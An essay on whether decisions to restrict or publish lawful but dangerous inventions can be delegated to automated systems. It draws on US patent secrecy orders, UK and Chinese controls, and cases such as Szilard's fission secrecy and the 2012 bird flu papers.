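# Whether decisions to restrict or share dangerous inventions can be delegated to automated systems

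## What is being decided, and what would it mean to delegate it?

A legal but dangerous invention is a device, method or finding that people may lawfully make and, unless an authority steps in, lawfully disclose, but that could cause grave harm if misused. Examples could include a laboratory technique that makes a virus easier to engineer, or a method that needs fewer resources to break the encryption that protects digital money. Somebody has to judge whether sharing or withholding the invention would better serve the public interest, meaning the good of everyone the decision affects, including people who have no say in it. Inventors, journal editors, funders and government offices make that judgement now, with some help from software. People disagree about whether it needs a human who can fairly take the praise or blame for it, or whether an institution, a fixed rule or an automated system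 could make it and carry the responsibility. An automated system is any software that sorts, scores or decides cases, from a keyword filter to an AI model that gives reasons.

### Lawful but dangerous

Where the law forbids a thing outright, as an international convention forbids germ weapons, legislators and diplomats have already made the decision, and only enforcement remains. Other dangerous inventions are legal, often because the law has not caught up. The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) lists among the main difficulties that science often advances faster than regulators can respond, and adds that many researchers may not recognise when others could misuse their work. Governments also leave some research unrestricted deliberately. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) notes that the US government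 has held since 1985 that the products of fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and that Germany's constitution protects freedom of research.

The underlying problem is usually called dual use, meaning that the same research, data or technology can serve both helpful and harmful ends. People once divided these uses into civilian and military. The bioethicist Bryn Williams-Jones, in *When Intent Isn’t Enough*, finds that far too simple, because findings cross between sectors and people adapt them in ways nobody planned. Nor can anyone draw up a list of facts that could only do harm. In 2001 Australian researchers who wanted to control mouse populations added an immune-system gene to the mousepox virus, and the modified virus killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so the published paper might have shown an attacker how to defeat the smallpox vaccine.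 Lewis and colleagues report that some experts nonetheless thought the paper had helped the security field, because it prompted work on drugs that would act where the vaccine failed.

### Between publishing everything and telling nobody

Sharing an invention means making it available to people outside the group that made it, up to full publication. Restricting it means stopping anywhere short of full disclosure. The two overlap, since a laboratory that sends its findings to forty vetted colleagues is doing both. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) points out that people disclosing an invention can vary what they release, to whom and when. For example, an AI developer can publish the basic insight and withhold the detailed results, the code, the data, the trained model or the easy-to-use tool.

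Delay is the mildest of these steps. Researchers who find a flaw in software commonly warn the maker first and publish once the maker has had time to fix it. OpenAI borrowed the idea in 2019 when it released its text generator GPT-2 in stages. A stronger step is to remove details. In 2011 a US advisory board asked two teams to leave key methods out of their papers on a bird flu virus they had altered to spread through the air between ferrets, though it reversed its recommendation the next year. Sharing a result only with vetted people, or having a government classify it, is stronger still.

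A recent variant is to disclose that a result exists but withhold how it works. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) announced that Google researchers had reduced the number of physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, needed to break the cryptography behind most cryptocurrencies by about twentyfold. They withheld the design and published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets outsiders check a claim without learning the method behind it. This would tell defenders how urgently to act without giving attackers a plan to copy.

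### A rule for sharing

The basic reasoning behind such choices fits on one line:

share when B > (p1 − p0) × H

B is the benefit of sharing and H is the harm that misuse would do. The probability of misuse is p1 if the inventor shares and p0 if the inventor withholds. p0 is subtracted from p1 because misuse is possible even if the inventor withholds, since other people may find the same thing.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the benefit of sharing an invention (B) is $50 million and the harm it could do (H) is $100 billion. The probability of that harm is 0.10% if the inventor shares it (p1) and 0.02% if the inventor restricts it (p0). Sharing then adds 0.08 percentage points of risk, or $80 million in expected harm. That exceeds the benefit, so the inventor should restrict. Now suppose p0 is 0.06%, because rivals are closer to the same discovery than anyone had thought. Sharing then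 adds only 0.04 points of risk, or $40 million in expected harm, so the inventor should share, even though the invention and the damage it could do are the same. The decision changes when the added risk crosses B divided by H, which here is 0.05%, or one chance in 2,000. Nobody has a record of past cases from which to measure a difference that small.

The rule is a compressed form of expected-value reasoning, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. The philosopher Thomas Douglas works through a fuller example in Rappert and Selgelid's *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013). A scientist could learn how to make a flu virus spread through the air. The knowledge has a 50% chance of yielding a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives and a 5% chance of enabling an attack that kills 100,000 people. On average, the project would save 2,500 lives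 and cause 5,000 deaths, so by this reasoning the scientist should not pursue it. Douglas first assumes that nobody else could make the discovery. When he drops that assumption, forgoing the project also carries risk, so the scientist must compare two gambles and p0 becomes relevant.

Estimating p0 is hard. Shevlane and Dafoe break it into three parts: whether attackers could make the discovery themselves, how readily they would share it with one another, and whether another research group would soon publish it anyway. They would leave out the last part, because if every group counts on the others to publish, every group can excuse its own publication. Instead, they tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. This is a sensible norm for a community, but a lone inventor following it would have to act on a lower p0 than they believe is correct.

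Google's withheld quantum design shows how high p0 can be. Craig Gidney, who made the discovery behind Google's announcement, describes in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) how André Schrottenloher, a researcher in Rennes, matched the secret design in about two months and slightly improved on it. Schrottenloher had read the group's earlier papers on another algorithm, which shared its most resource-intensive step with the hidden one. Gidney adds that announcing a withheld result draws people to the problem and reveals that it has a solution. Openly declaring a restriction may therefore raise p0 by itself. Schrottenloher was not an attacker, but anyone could read his version once he had posted it.

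Sharing can also make misuse less likely, because it helps defenders. A software maker can often write a fix within weeks and send it to every user automatically. If this effect is strong enough, p1 drops below p0, the right-hand side of the rule turns negative, and the rule favors sharing even when B is zero. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming the same outside software. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from any one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to give up master-keyed locks. Some viruses still have no vaccine despite attempts to develop one.

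### Facts to estimate and values to choose

Both probabilities are matters of fact, however poorly anyone knows them. B and H combine facts with value judgements. We can estimate how many people a misuse would kill, but we have to choose how to weigh those deaths against a treatment that reaches patients two years sooner, or against researchers' freedom to publish. In the second case above, where the rule favoured sharing, suppose one committee member gives the harm twice the weight that the others do. For that member, H becomes 200 billion and the expected added harm goes back up to 80 million, so the member votes to restrict while agreeing with the others about every fact.

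Douglas doubts that any single scale captures everything at stake. Counting years of healthy life, for example, leaves out the privacy that people would lose to new security measures after an attack. The form of the rule also contains less obvious choices. It treats an even chance of great good or equal harm as just as acceptable as a guarantee of neither, though a cautious person would prefer the guarantee. It also gives harm that a terrorist does with a published finding the same weight as harm that the scientist does directly, though many moral theories would weigh them differently. Some philosophers would therefore let machines make the estimates but leave the decisions to people.

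Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022), in *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*, object instead that a rule of this kind easily excuses censorship. They think a government could rightly stop a laboratory from publishing an easy way to make a pathogen as contagious, deadly and untreatable as smallpox, but they worry about an agency that weighs harms and benefits by itself. Repressive governments routinely justify censorship by the danger of what they suppress. Honest regulators have skewed incentives too, since the public will blame them for a disaster they allowed but rarely credit them with a cure they did not obstruct. In the case with p0 at 0.06%, a regulator who undervalues the benefit by a quarter puts it at 37.5 million, below the 40 million of expected harm, and restricts an invention that would have left the public better off. Researchers who cannot predict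 such decisions then avoid harmless projects as well.

Evans and colleagues argue that giving scientific freedom extra weight in the sum does not solve this problem if regulators still set the weight at their own discretion. They would have a body independent of short-term political pressure make the decision, and let it suppress research only for a compelling purpose, by narrow means, and when no milder step would work. They would also limit what can count towards H. A pandemic counts because all reasonable parties recognise it as a grave harm, but political embarrassment does not. As an example of suppression to avoid embarrassment, they cite officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency who tried in 2003 to suppress data on global temperatures. These remedies keep the calculation but constrain whoever performs it, which seems right, though someone must still judge whether a purpose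 is compelling.

### Two unequal mistakes

The rule as written treats wrongly sharing an invention and wrongly restricting it as equal errors, but in practice only sharing is irreversible. It takes "just one well-meaning scientist" to release dangerous technical knowledge beyond recall, according to *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*. An inventor who restricts an invention can usually decide to share it later.

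This gives waiting a value that the rule leaves out. Using the invented figures again, suppose p0 is probably 0.06% but has a one-in-ten chance of being 0.02%. Sharing today gains 10 million if p0 is 0.06% and loses 30 million if it is 0.02%. The average gain is 6 million, so under the rule the inventor should share. But if a year's inquiry would show which figure is right, the inventor could wait, share only if p0 is 0.06%, and gain 9 million on average. Waiting is better if the year's delay loses less than 3 million. Lewis and colleagues reach a similar view without the arithmetic. They think uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating it has larger consequences than overestimating it.

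But the delay does some harm, and it can make people less safe. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that no existing antitoxin seemed to neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence until someone had a remedy. This also reduced the number of laboratories able to look for one. When other laboratories did obtain the strain, they found that an existing antitoxin worked, and the sequence was published in 2015. The restriction was reversible, but it prolonged the mistake that had prompted it. Long restrictions can also have effects that persist after they are lifted. Evans and colleagues mention the charge that nuclear secrecy held back civilian nuclear power by confining knowledge to security workers and to firms rich enough to obtain clearances.

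### Degrees of delegation

To delegate a decision is to give another agent or system the authority to settle it. Asking for advice is not delegation, because the asker still decides. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), which deals with supply chains, separates authority (which decisions a system may make) from autonomy (how independently it carries them out). Neither follows from how capable the system is. A developer can, for example, require a very capable system to consult its user before every step. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision and grades it by the user's role, from an operator who directs everything, through an approver, to an observer who only watches.

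Suppose a journal receives 10,000 manuscripts a year. If its editors ask an AI model how likely rivals are to repeat a finding and then make up their own minds, the model is giving advice. The editors might instead have software flag 200 papers for expert review and send the other 9,800 through the ordinary process. This step, which most people would call sorting, delegates more than it seems to, because the software has decided that no expert on misuse will look at any dangerous paper among the 9,800.

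In another arrangement, the system chooses the outcome, such as a six-month delay, but an editor must approve it before it takes effect. How much the editor still decides depends on whether they have the time and knowledge to refuse. Under full delegation, the system's decision takes effect without approval, and people at most monitor the system and switch it off if it goes wrong. The journal can also combine these arrangements, for instance by letting software hold a paper back without approval but allowing only a person to release one. This would fit the difference between wrongly holding a paper back and wrongly releasing it.

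*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists features of a task that affect how far to delegate it. It recommends stricter safeguards when the effects can't be undone, and either a more trusted delegate or more intensive oversight when the result is hard to check. Publishing a dangerous method can't be undone, and the decision is hard to check because, if no disaster follows, no one can tell whether it was wise or lucky. Decisions can also be delegated to a fixed rule instead of software. When a legislature writes a list of pathogens whose study needs a permit, it decides cases it has never seen and leaves very little for the clerk who applies the list to decide.

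### Kinds of responsibility

Suppose a journal's software clears a paper, an editor publishes it, and two years later someone uses it to make a poison. The question of who is responsible can mean several different things, which Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) distinguish in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, building on the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

The software, the editor, the authors and the poisoner all helped to cause the result. Under the test that Porter and colleagues adopt, a cause is a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the result, and a result can have many causes. Something can cause harm without being at fault for it. A duty comes from one's role and exists before any harm occurs, as the editor's duty to check for danger did. The software had a task, but Porter and colleagues hold that only people and institutions can have moral or legal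 duties.

Answerability is the duty and ability to give one's reasons for a decision to the people it affects. Porter and colleagues think it is reasonable to demand reasons from someone who helped cause an outcome, could have acted differently and could have foreseen the consequences. Most philosophical accounts of moral responsibility share roughly these three conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*. A person is to blame only if they meet these conditions and also fell short of a duty or of the care that people owe one another. An editor who took expert advice and weighed the case honestly but judged wrongly owes the victims an explanation, but may deserve no blame.

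Legal liability for negligence requires a duty of care, a breach of it, and a harm that the breach caused and that the duty was meant to prevent. An employer can be liable for an employee's wrong without having done anything wrong itself, so a court might make the publisher pay for an editor's carelessness. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on military AI, draws on a declaration that adds the question of character, or how trustworthy the person or organisation is. The declaration also treats responsibility as owed to someone, so one should always ask to whom. For a dangerous invention, the answer includes strangers who will never hear that anyone made a decision.

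Researchers disagree about whether these responsibilities move with the authority to decide. Tomašev and colleagues define delegation between people and AI systems as including a transfer of responsibility and accountability, though they may mean the kind of transfer that happens when a manager assigns work. Porter and colleagues hold that nobody can transfer moral duties to an AI system, because it cannot choose to act differently. They suspect that people could use talk of such a transfer to escape their own duties. On that view, the editor who lets the software decide gives up control over the outcome but must still answer for it.

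## How do governments decide which inventions to keep secret?

The United States has had a peacetime legal process for these decisions since 1951, when the Invention Secrecy Act extended powers Congress had granted during earlier wars (Locke, 2019). A patent gives an inventor the right to stop others from making or selling an invention for a limited time, and in return the government publishes how the invention works. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) therefore sees hundreds of thousands of inventions before the public does. Under the Act, it can withhold a patent and issue a secrecy order, which forbids the inventor to disclose the invention. The law covers inventions made in the United States, whatever the inventor's nationality. Inventors who never apply for a patent do not go through the process.

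### Two minutes at the patent office

Every patent application goes through a security screening. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* summarises an October 2025 court filing in which the patent examiners' union described this work. Of nearly 9,000 examiners, 25 do the screening as a side duty, and they spend little more than two minutes on each application. At two minutes each, the 600,000 applications a year that the union mentions would take 20,000 hours, or about 20 working weeks for each screener.

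The union was fighting an order by President Trump that stripped examiners of bargaining rights on national security grounds, so it had a reason to play down their security work. It told the court that the office does not assess whether releasing an application could harm national security. *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, the chapter of the U.S. Code that contains the Act, gives the office a larger role. If the government has no property interest in an invention, the Commissioner of Patents must let the defence agencies inspect the application whenever disclosure "might, in the opinion of the Commissioner", harm national security.

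Both accounts are partly right, because the screeners work from a list of sensitive technologies that the defence agencies supply. The people who write the list decide which fields matter, and the screener decides whether an invention belongs to one of them. The public cannot check which fields were chosen. The Federation of American Scientists (2010), a research group that collects and publishes records on government secrecy, reported that the government had refused a freedom of information request for the current list. Two older versions, one from 1971 and a redacted one from 2009, are available through the group's index, *Invention Secrecy*. Their 22 main headings are almost identical and range from explosives to meteorology, but none names biology. A modified virus might still fall under weapons or miscellaneous, but a screener would have two minutes to make that connection.

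If the screener does not refer an application, it goes to ordinary examination and is normally published 18 months after filing, possibly without any defence official having read it. The screener has then made the same kind of decision as the journal software in the earlier example, which selected the papers that experts on misuse would not see. Locke explains that the law also treats six months of silence from the office after filing as permission to apply for patents abroad.

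### The agency's opinion

An application that the screener refers goes to the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy and any other agency that the President has designated, such as the Department of Homeland Security. Each person who reads it must sign and date an acknowledgement, which stays in the file. An agency that wants the invention kept secret must conclude that disclosure *would* harm national security, whereas the Commissioner needed only to think that it *might* in order to refer it. If the government itself has a property interest in the invention, the Commissioner must order secrecy when the head of the interested agency thinks that disclosure *might* harm national security.

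Within the Defense Department, the Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA) runs the review. According to its *Patent Security Reviews*, DTSA circulates applications to the armed services and defence agencies through a web-based system, then sends the patent office the department's collective recommendation. If any one of the reviewing departments recommends secrecy, the Commissioner has to order it. To use invented figures, if five agencies review a harmless invention and each has an independent 2% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, the chance that at least one objects is almost 10%. The same arrangement is very good at catching real dangers, because if each agency had an independent 20% chance of overlooking one, all five would overlook it only about three times in 10,000. The process therefore strongly favours secrecy once an application reaches the agencies. Before that,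 it strongly favours publication, because a single screener can let an application through.

It is hard to tell who makes the decision. The Commissioner signs the secrecy order but cannot refuse it. By law the agency head's opinion is decisive, but agency heads can delegate their powers, and the Secretary of Defense is unlikely to read patent applications personally. In practice, a reviewer in the Navy or the Air Force probably forms the opinion, and superiors adopt it.

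When an inventor files a patent application in the United States that is already secret in another NATO country, a NATO agreement authorises an automatic matching secrecy order. American officials might form no opinion of their own, because the United States has delegated the judgement to its ally through a fixed rule.

Whoever forms the opinion considers less than the rule for sharing in the previous section would require. The finding concerns harm to national security, and no official has to estimate the benefit of publication (B) or the chance of misuse if the invention stays secret (p0). The law says that secrecy should last as long as the national interest requires, which could be read generously to include the benefits. Officials consider p0 only if the inventor raises it. Under the regulations in USPTO's *Secrecy Orders* (2022), an inventor can petition to lift an order by showing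 that it is futile, for instance because someone has already published the same thing.

Orders also differ in severity. The mildest type mainly controls exports and lets the inventor file for patents in certain friendly countries. Another treats the invention like any other classified material. The third, a general order, forbids disclosure to anyone without the Commissioner's written consent, though a permit often relaxes this. All of them cover the invention as well as the application, so an inventor cannot publish the idea in a journal instead. An inventor who has already described it to another American must warn that person about the order. If the listener was a foreigner, the inventor must not mention the order to them and must report the conversation to the patent office. Breaking an order can bring a $10,000 fine and two years in prison.

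### Renewal, appeal and compensation

In peacetime a secrecy order lasts at most a year, and the agency that asked for it can renew it only by determining that the national interest still requires secrecy. But orders continue automatically throughout a declared national emergency, and the emergency that President Truman declared in 1950 kept them in force without renewal until the late 1970s.

An inventor who objects to a secrecy order must first petition the patent office, which forwards the petition to the defence agency to decide, according to USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025). The same notice estimates that the office will receive only five petitions a year to lift an order, and twenty to change one or permit some disclosure. If the agency refuses to lift the order, the inventor has 60 days to appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes the patent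 office. The Secretary is the first person outside the defence agencies who can overrule them. In *Your patent sucks*, the patent attorney Steve Hansen (2026) warns inventors that they cannot simply ask a court to lift an order.

An inventor whose invention is under a secrecy order can seek compensation for the damage the order did and for any use the government made of the invention. The inventor first applies to the agency that caused the order. If they cannot agree on an amount, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. For example, an agency that estimates the loss at $200,000 could pay $150,000 immediately, and the inventor would have to persuade a court to award more. Hansen notes that this is difficult because an invention that never reached the market has no sales from which to calculate a loss.

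Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, a married couple, proposed protecting aircraft from heat-seeking missiles by spraying liquid from the back of the plane, and the Air Force had the idea made secret. In 2014 they sued for compensation and also argued that the Invention Secrecy Act violated their freedom of speech. The Federation of American Scientists (2016) reported that the court dismissed the free speech claim because the government had already lifted the secrecy orders, so the couple no longer had a continuing injury. In December 2015 the government paid them $63,000 to end the case. Financial Advisor's *Congratulations, Your Genius Patent Is Now a Military Secret*, a reprinted Bloomberg article, describes this as a rare instance of private inventors being paid, and says the settlement ended a lawsuit that might have threatened the law. An agency can therefore avoid a ruling on the Act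 by lifting the secrecy order or settling with the inventor.

### How many inventions stay secret

The patent office releases the total number of secrecy orders for each fiscal year, which ends on 30 September, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists these totals. A "John Doe" order is a secrecy order on a private inventor without government sponsorship.

| Fiscal year | New orders | John Doe orders among them | Orders lifted | In force at year's end |
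|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 21 | 8 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 29 | 0 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 1 | 6 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 25 | 27 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 0 | 40 | 6,471 |
| 2025 (secondhand) | 102 | 18 | 30 | 6,543 |

The last row does not come directly from the patent office. Hansen gave the number in force and the number of John Doe orders in a talk in February 2026. The other two figures are from *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), an unsigned web page that is dated earlier than the year it describes. The sourcing is weak, but the numbers are consistent, since 6,471 plus 102 minus 30 is 6,543.

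The union told the court that about 50 applications a year end in an order, far fewer than the 356 in fiscal 2024. Its figure fits 2020 and 2021, so the union may have used an old number. It may also have meant only John Doe orders, since there were 49 of those in fiscal 2016 and, according to the Federation of American Scientists, 43 in fiscal 2018. The union's total of 600,000 applications is also higher than the 475,233 new ones that USPTO (2026) reported to Congress for fiscal 2025, probably because it includes requests to continue examining old applications. By the union's figures, one application in 12,000 ends in an order, compared with about one in 1,300 by the office's own figures for fiscal 2024.

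The jump in new secrecy orders in 2024 came from the government's own work. The Navy sponsored 168 of them, up from 55 the year before, and the Air Force sponsored 113, up from 43. None of the 356 new orders was a John Doe order, the kind imposed on private inventors working without government funding. The patent office's table doesn't include a reason for the rise, but it offers little evidence that private inventors are being silenced. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the government is silencing itself in most such cases, because the invention came from a military laboratory or a publicly funded contractor.

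The John Doe orders are more informative about delegation because a private invention usually comes to the government's attention only if a screener picks it out. An agency that paid for an invention should already know about it and can ask for secrecy without a screener's help. If we take the fiscal 2025 figures at face value, screening led to a John Doe order 18 times in 475,233 applications, or about once in 26,000. Software that took over the screening would have to be extraordinarily accurate to find so few cases without raising many false alarms. The statistics record only the inventions that screeners caught, so nobody knows how many dangerous ones they missed.

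### Britain and China

The American test covers only national security, which leaves out some dangerous inventions. A simple way to make a poison at home could kill many people but have no military importance. Section 22 of the UK Patents Act 1977 covers both kinds of danger. For national security, the comptroller, who heads the British patent office, checks applications against a government minister's descriptions of sensitive information. For public safety, the comptroller needs no such description and can restrict any application whose publication might endanger the public, but only until three months after the date when it would normally be published. The application stays secret for longer only if the minister finds that publication would be harmful.

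The British process therefore lets an official respond to a danger that nobody listed in advance, and then requires a minister to take over the decision. The minister must reconsider each restriction within nine months of the filing date and at least once a year after that. However, British inventors are worse off than American ones in that the Act denies them the usual right to appeal to the Patents Court against the comptroller's secrecy directions, and compensation for hardship is at the minister's discretion and needs the Treasury's consent.

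China has proposed to control a whole field with a list. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) that the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but does not cover letting foreigners use one through a website, an app or a programming interface. Like the partial releases in the previous section, this would let people use an invention without possessing it.

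The draft also exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases, where a restriction could achieve little because p0 is already close to p1. Companies can use the list to predict much of what it will mean for them, which American patent applicants cannot do. But a published list shows competitors which technologies a government considers most valuable, and it goes out of date quickly in a field like AI. The draft already has some force, because companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final version takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

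### Who answers for a secrecy order?

Defenders of the American process can point to several people who are accountable for a secrecy order. The order names the agency that sponsored it, and the inventor can ask that agency which parts of the application are sensitive. Removing those parts is sometimes enough to get the order lifted. Signed acknowledgements show who has read the file. An official must renew the order every year, a cabinet member hears appeals, and a court can decide what the inventor is owed. Inventors sometimes succeed in challenging an order. An inventor named Geer persuaded the Air Force to release his method for tracking stealth aircraft and received a patent in 2011. In 1978 the inventors of a telephone voice scrambler complained to the newspapers, and the National Security Agency withdrew its order within months.

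Critics reply that the inventor has little to argue against. The criteria are secret, and the legal test is whether an official holds an opinion, which is hard to prove wrong. The agency that wanted the order also decides the first petition against it and makes the first offer of compensation. One defense of the secret criteria is that a detailed list would show hostile governments where to look. Letting an agency review its own decision is harder to defend, since the government could assign the review to officials elsewhere who have security clearances.

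Renewals are the best evidence on whether officials reconsider secrecy orders. In fiscal 2018 the agencies lifted 77 of the 5,784 orders in force at the start of the year, or 1.3%. In fiscal 2021 they lifted none of 5,915. If a careful review would find one order in a thousand out of date, and the cases are independent, the probability of finding none among 5,915 is about 0.3%. The pandemic may have delayed some paperwork that year, and most of these orders cover military work that may deserve many years of secrecy. Even so, it is hard to believe that officials reconsidered nearly 6,000 inventions and reached the same answer each time. Renewing orders without reconsidering them amounts to following a fixed rule, even though the law describes each renewal as a human determination.

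Some of the people harmed by such a habit cannot complain or ask an agency for its reasons, because they don't know that the secret inventions they could have used exist. In *Do Patents Enable Disclosure?* (2023), Gaétan de Rassenfosse and colleagues compared inventions that had been under secrecy orders with similar ones that had not, and found that later inventors built on the secret ones much less, even after the orders ended. Steven Aftergood, who tracks secrecy orders for the Federation of American Scientists, is less worried about what the public has lost. In the Financial Advisor reprint, he describes most of the released inventions as fairly mundane. The two findings are compatible, since even a modest improvement can save other engineers some work.

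Officials are therefore more accountable for following the procedure than for their judgements. An inventor can find out which agency imposed the order and whether it met the deadlines, but will seldom learn why it thought the invention dangerous or whether anyone considered the benefits. Because the screener, the reviewer, the agency head and the Commissioner each contribute only a part, it may make more sense to hold the institution responsible than any one of them, if an institution can bear responsibility at all. Mistaken decisions to allow publication get even less scrutiny, because the Act lets inventors challenge an order but gives people harmed by a published invention no way to ask why a screener let it through.

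## Who decides when the law leaves the inventor free?

Secrecy orders apply only to inventions that somebody tries to patent. A scientist who wants to publish a paper, or a company that wants to release an AI model, usually doesn't need an official's permission. The inventor decides, along with anyone else involved in disclosure, such as colleagues, funders and journal editors. They sometimes ask an outside body for advice, and occasionally let one decide.

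### Szilard and Joliot

The physicist Leo Szilard tried official secrecy before he tried persuasion. In 1934 he applied for a British patent on the nuclear chain reaction, in which neutrons from one atom set off reactions in others, and later offered it to the government to keep it secret. The War Office saw no need for secrecy, but the Admiralty accepted the patent in 1936.

The idea became urgent in January 1939, when chemists in Berlin reported that neutrons could split uranium atoms. If each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might power a bomb. No law stopped physicists from measuring and publishing that number. On 2 February Szilard, by then in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot, the head of the strongest French group. He warned that such bombs would be extremely dangerous in the hands of certain governments and raised the possibility of not publishing some results.

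Szilard also had to persuade his own colleagues. By mid-March he and Enrico Fermi, working in separate teams at Columbia University, had both found the extra neutrons. Fermi disliked secrecy but went along with the others, and they asked the *Physical Review* to hold their papers. Joliot's team had meanwhile sent *Nature* its own finding that splitting uranium released neutrons, and the journal printed it on 18 March. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an ally of Szilard, cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would still send papers to the journals, so that the date of submission protected their claim to have been first, but the journals would delay printing them.

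Joliot and his colleagues replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because American newspapers had already heard about similar work. The Columbia teams then released their papers. On 22 April the French published an estimate of about 3.5 neutrons per split, which was too high but made a chain reaction look very likely. Within days, physicists in Göttingen and Hamburg alerted the German government to the possibilities of uranium. They might have done so anyway, since the original discovery was German.

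Szilard's plan needed every capable group to agree, so Joliot could defeat it alone, a pattern now known as the unilateralist's curse. Joliot was in effect estimating p0, the probability of misuse if he kept quiet. He thought others would publish whatever he did, so his silence would achieve nothing. His estimate was fair, but he made it during a race he hoped to win, and his refusal to keep quiet helped make it true.

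Withholding worked better once the war had begun. In 1940 Fermi's team found that graphite absorbs few enough neutrons to be useful in a reactor, and Szilard insisted on keeping the result secret. The German physicist Walther Bothe tested impure graphite and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and the German project came to depend on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much this delayed Germany. Meanwhile, the physicist Gregory Breit had organised a committee that reviewed uranium papers for American journals and decided which to hold back. The committee had no legal powers, but it let authors keep their submission dates, much as Weisskopf had proposed, and they complied.

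### Wiener's letter

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded the study of control and communication in machines and animals, acted alone and in public. When a guided-missile researcher at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of a paper he had written for the government during the war, Wiener refused. *The Atlantic Monthly* printed his letter in January 1947 under the title *A Scientist Rebels*. He argued that after Hiroshima, supplying scientific information was not necessarily innocent. He believed guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would not protect Americans. He did not expect to publish future work that could do damage in the hands of irresponsible militarists.

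Wiener concedes in the letter that his refusal would keep little from the missile designers. The government owned the paper, so the researcher could ask the government for it. The paper was probably Wiener's 1942 report on prediction, which appeared as a book in 1949. The effect on missiles alone therefore gave him little reason to withhold a copy.

But Wiener also cared about what he took part in. He did not want to help bomb defenceless people, and so, he wrote, he "must take a serious responsibility" for choosing who he shared his ideas with. The rule for sharing leaves this reason out. He also hoped to influence others, and said he was publicising the letter so that scientists in a similar position could decide independently.

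Wiener, who later warned about leaving decisions to machines, greatly harmed his career, finances and reputation by turning down military and corporate projects, according to *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery* (Technology and Society, 2017). When the historian Steve Heims asked mathematicians and scientists about Wiener's social concerns, they typically answered that he was a great mathematician but an eccentric, and that they could not take him seriously outside his expertise. Relying on individual conscience therefore requires people who will accept such losses, and most of Wiener's colleagues did not.

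### The bird flu papers

By 2011 the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The US government, which had helped fund both projects, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review the papers before publication.

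The board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and the mutations that would let someone repeat the work. The board could only advise. The government endorsed the recommendation and passed it to the authors and editors, who were legally free to ignore it. The editors were willing to cooperate if the government set up a way to give the missing details to researchers who needed them, for instance to recognise the same mutations in wild birds. In January 2012, leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but the pause lasted about a year.

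In February the World Health Organization convened a group of mostly flu researchers, which favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The American board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions. This time it voted 18 to 0 for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's.

Some of the facts had changed, or at least the board's understanding of them. Fouchier clarified that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died from it. Members also heard that some of the mutations already existed in wild viruses, so publishing them could help people watching for an outbreak. Officials had found no practical and lawful way to share the missing details with only selected researchers, so the partial release that the board had recommended in 2011 would have kept those details from nearly everyone.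 Michael Osterholm, a board member who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained in a letter that officials had arranged the second meeting to favour publication.

The board's vote still did not settle the matter, because the Dutch government ruled that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his paper abroad. He objected that this was censorship but applied, and officials granted the licence in late April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Two research teams, two journals, an advisory board and two governments had taken part, and none of them had clear authority over the whole decision.

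### Letting a third party choose the readers

In 2025, *Science* published a paper under the kind of arrangement that officials had failed to create in 2012. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, concerns the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. Some of its data and software could help a person evade those checks, so the journal left this material out and the researchers gave it to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva.

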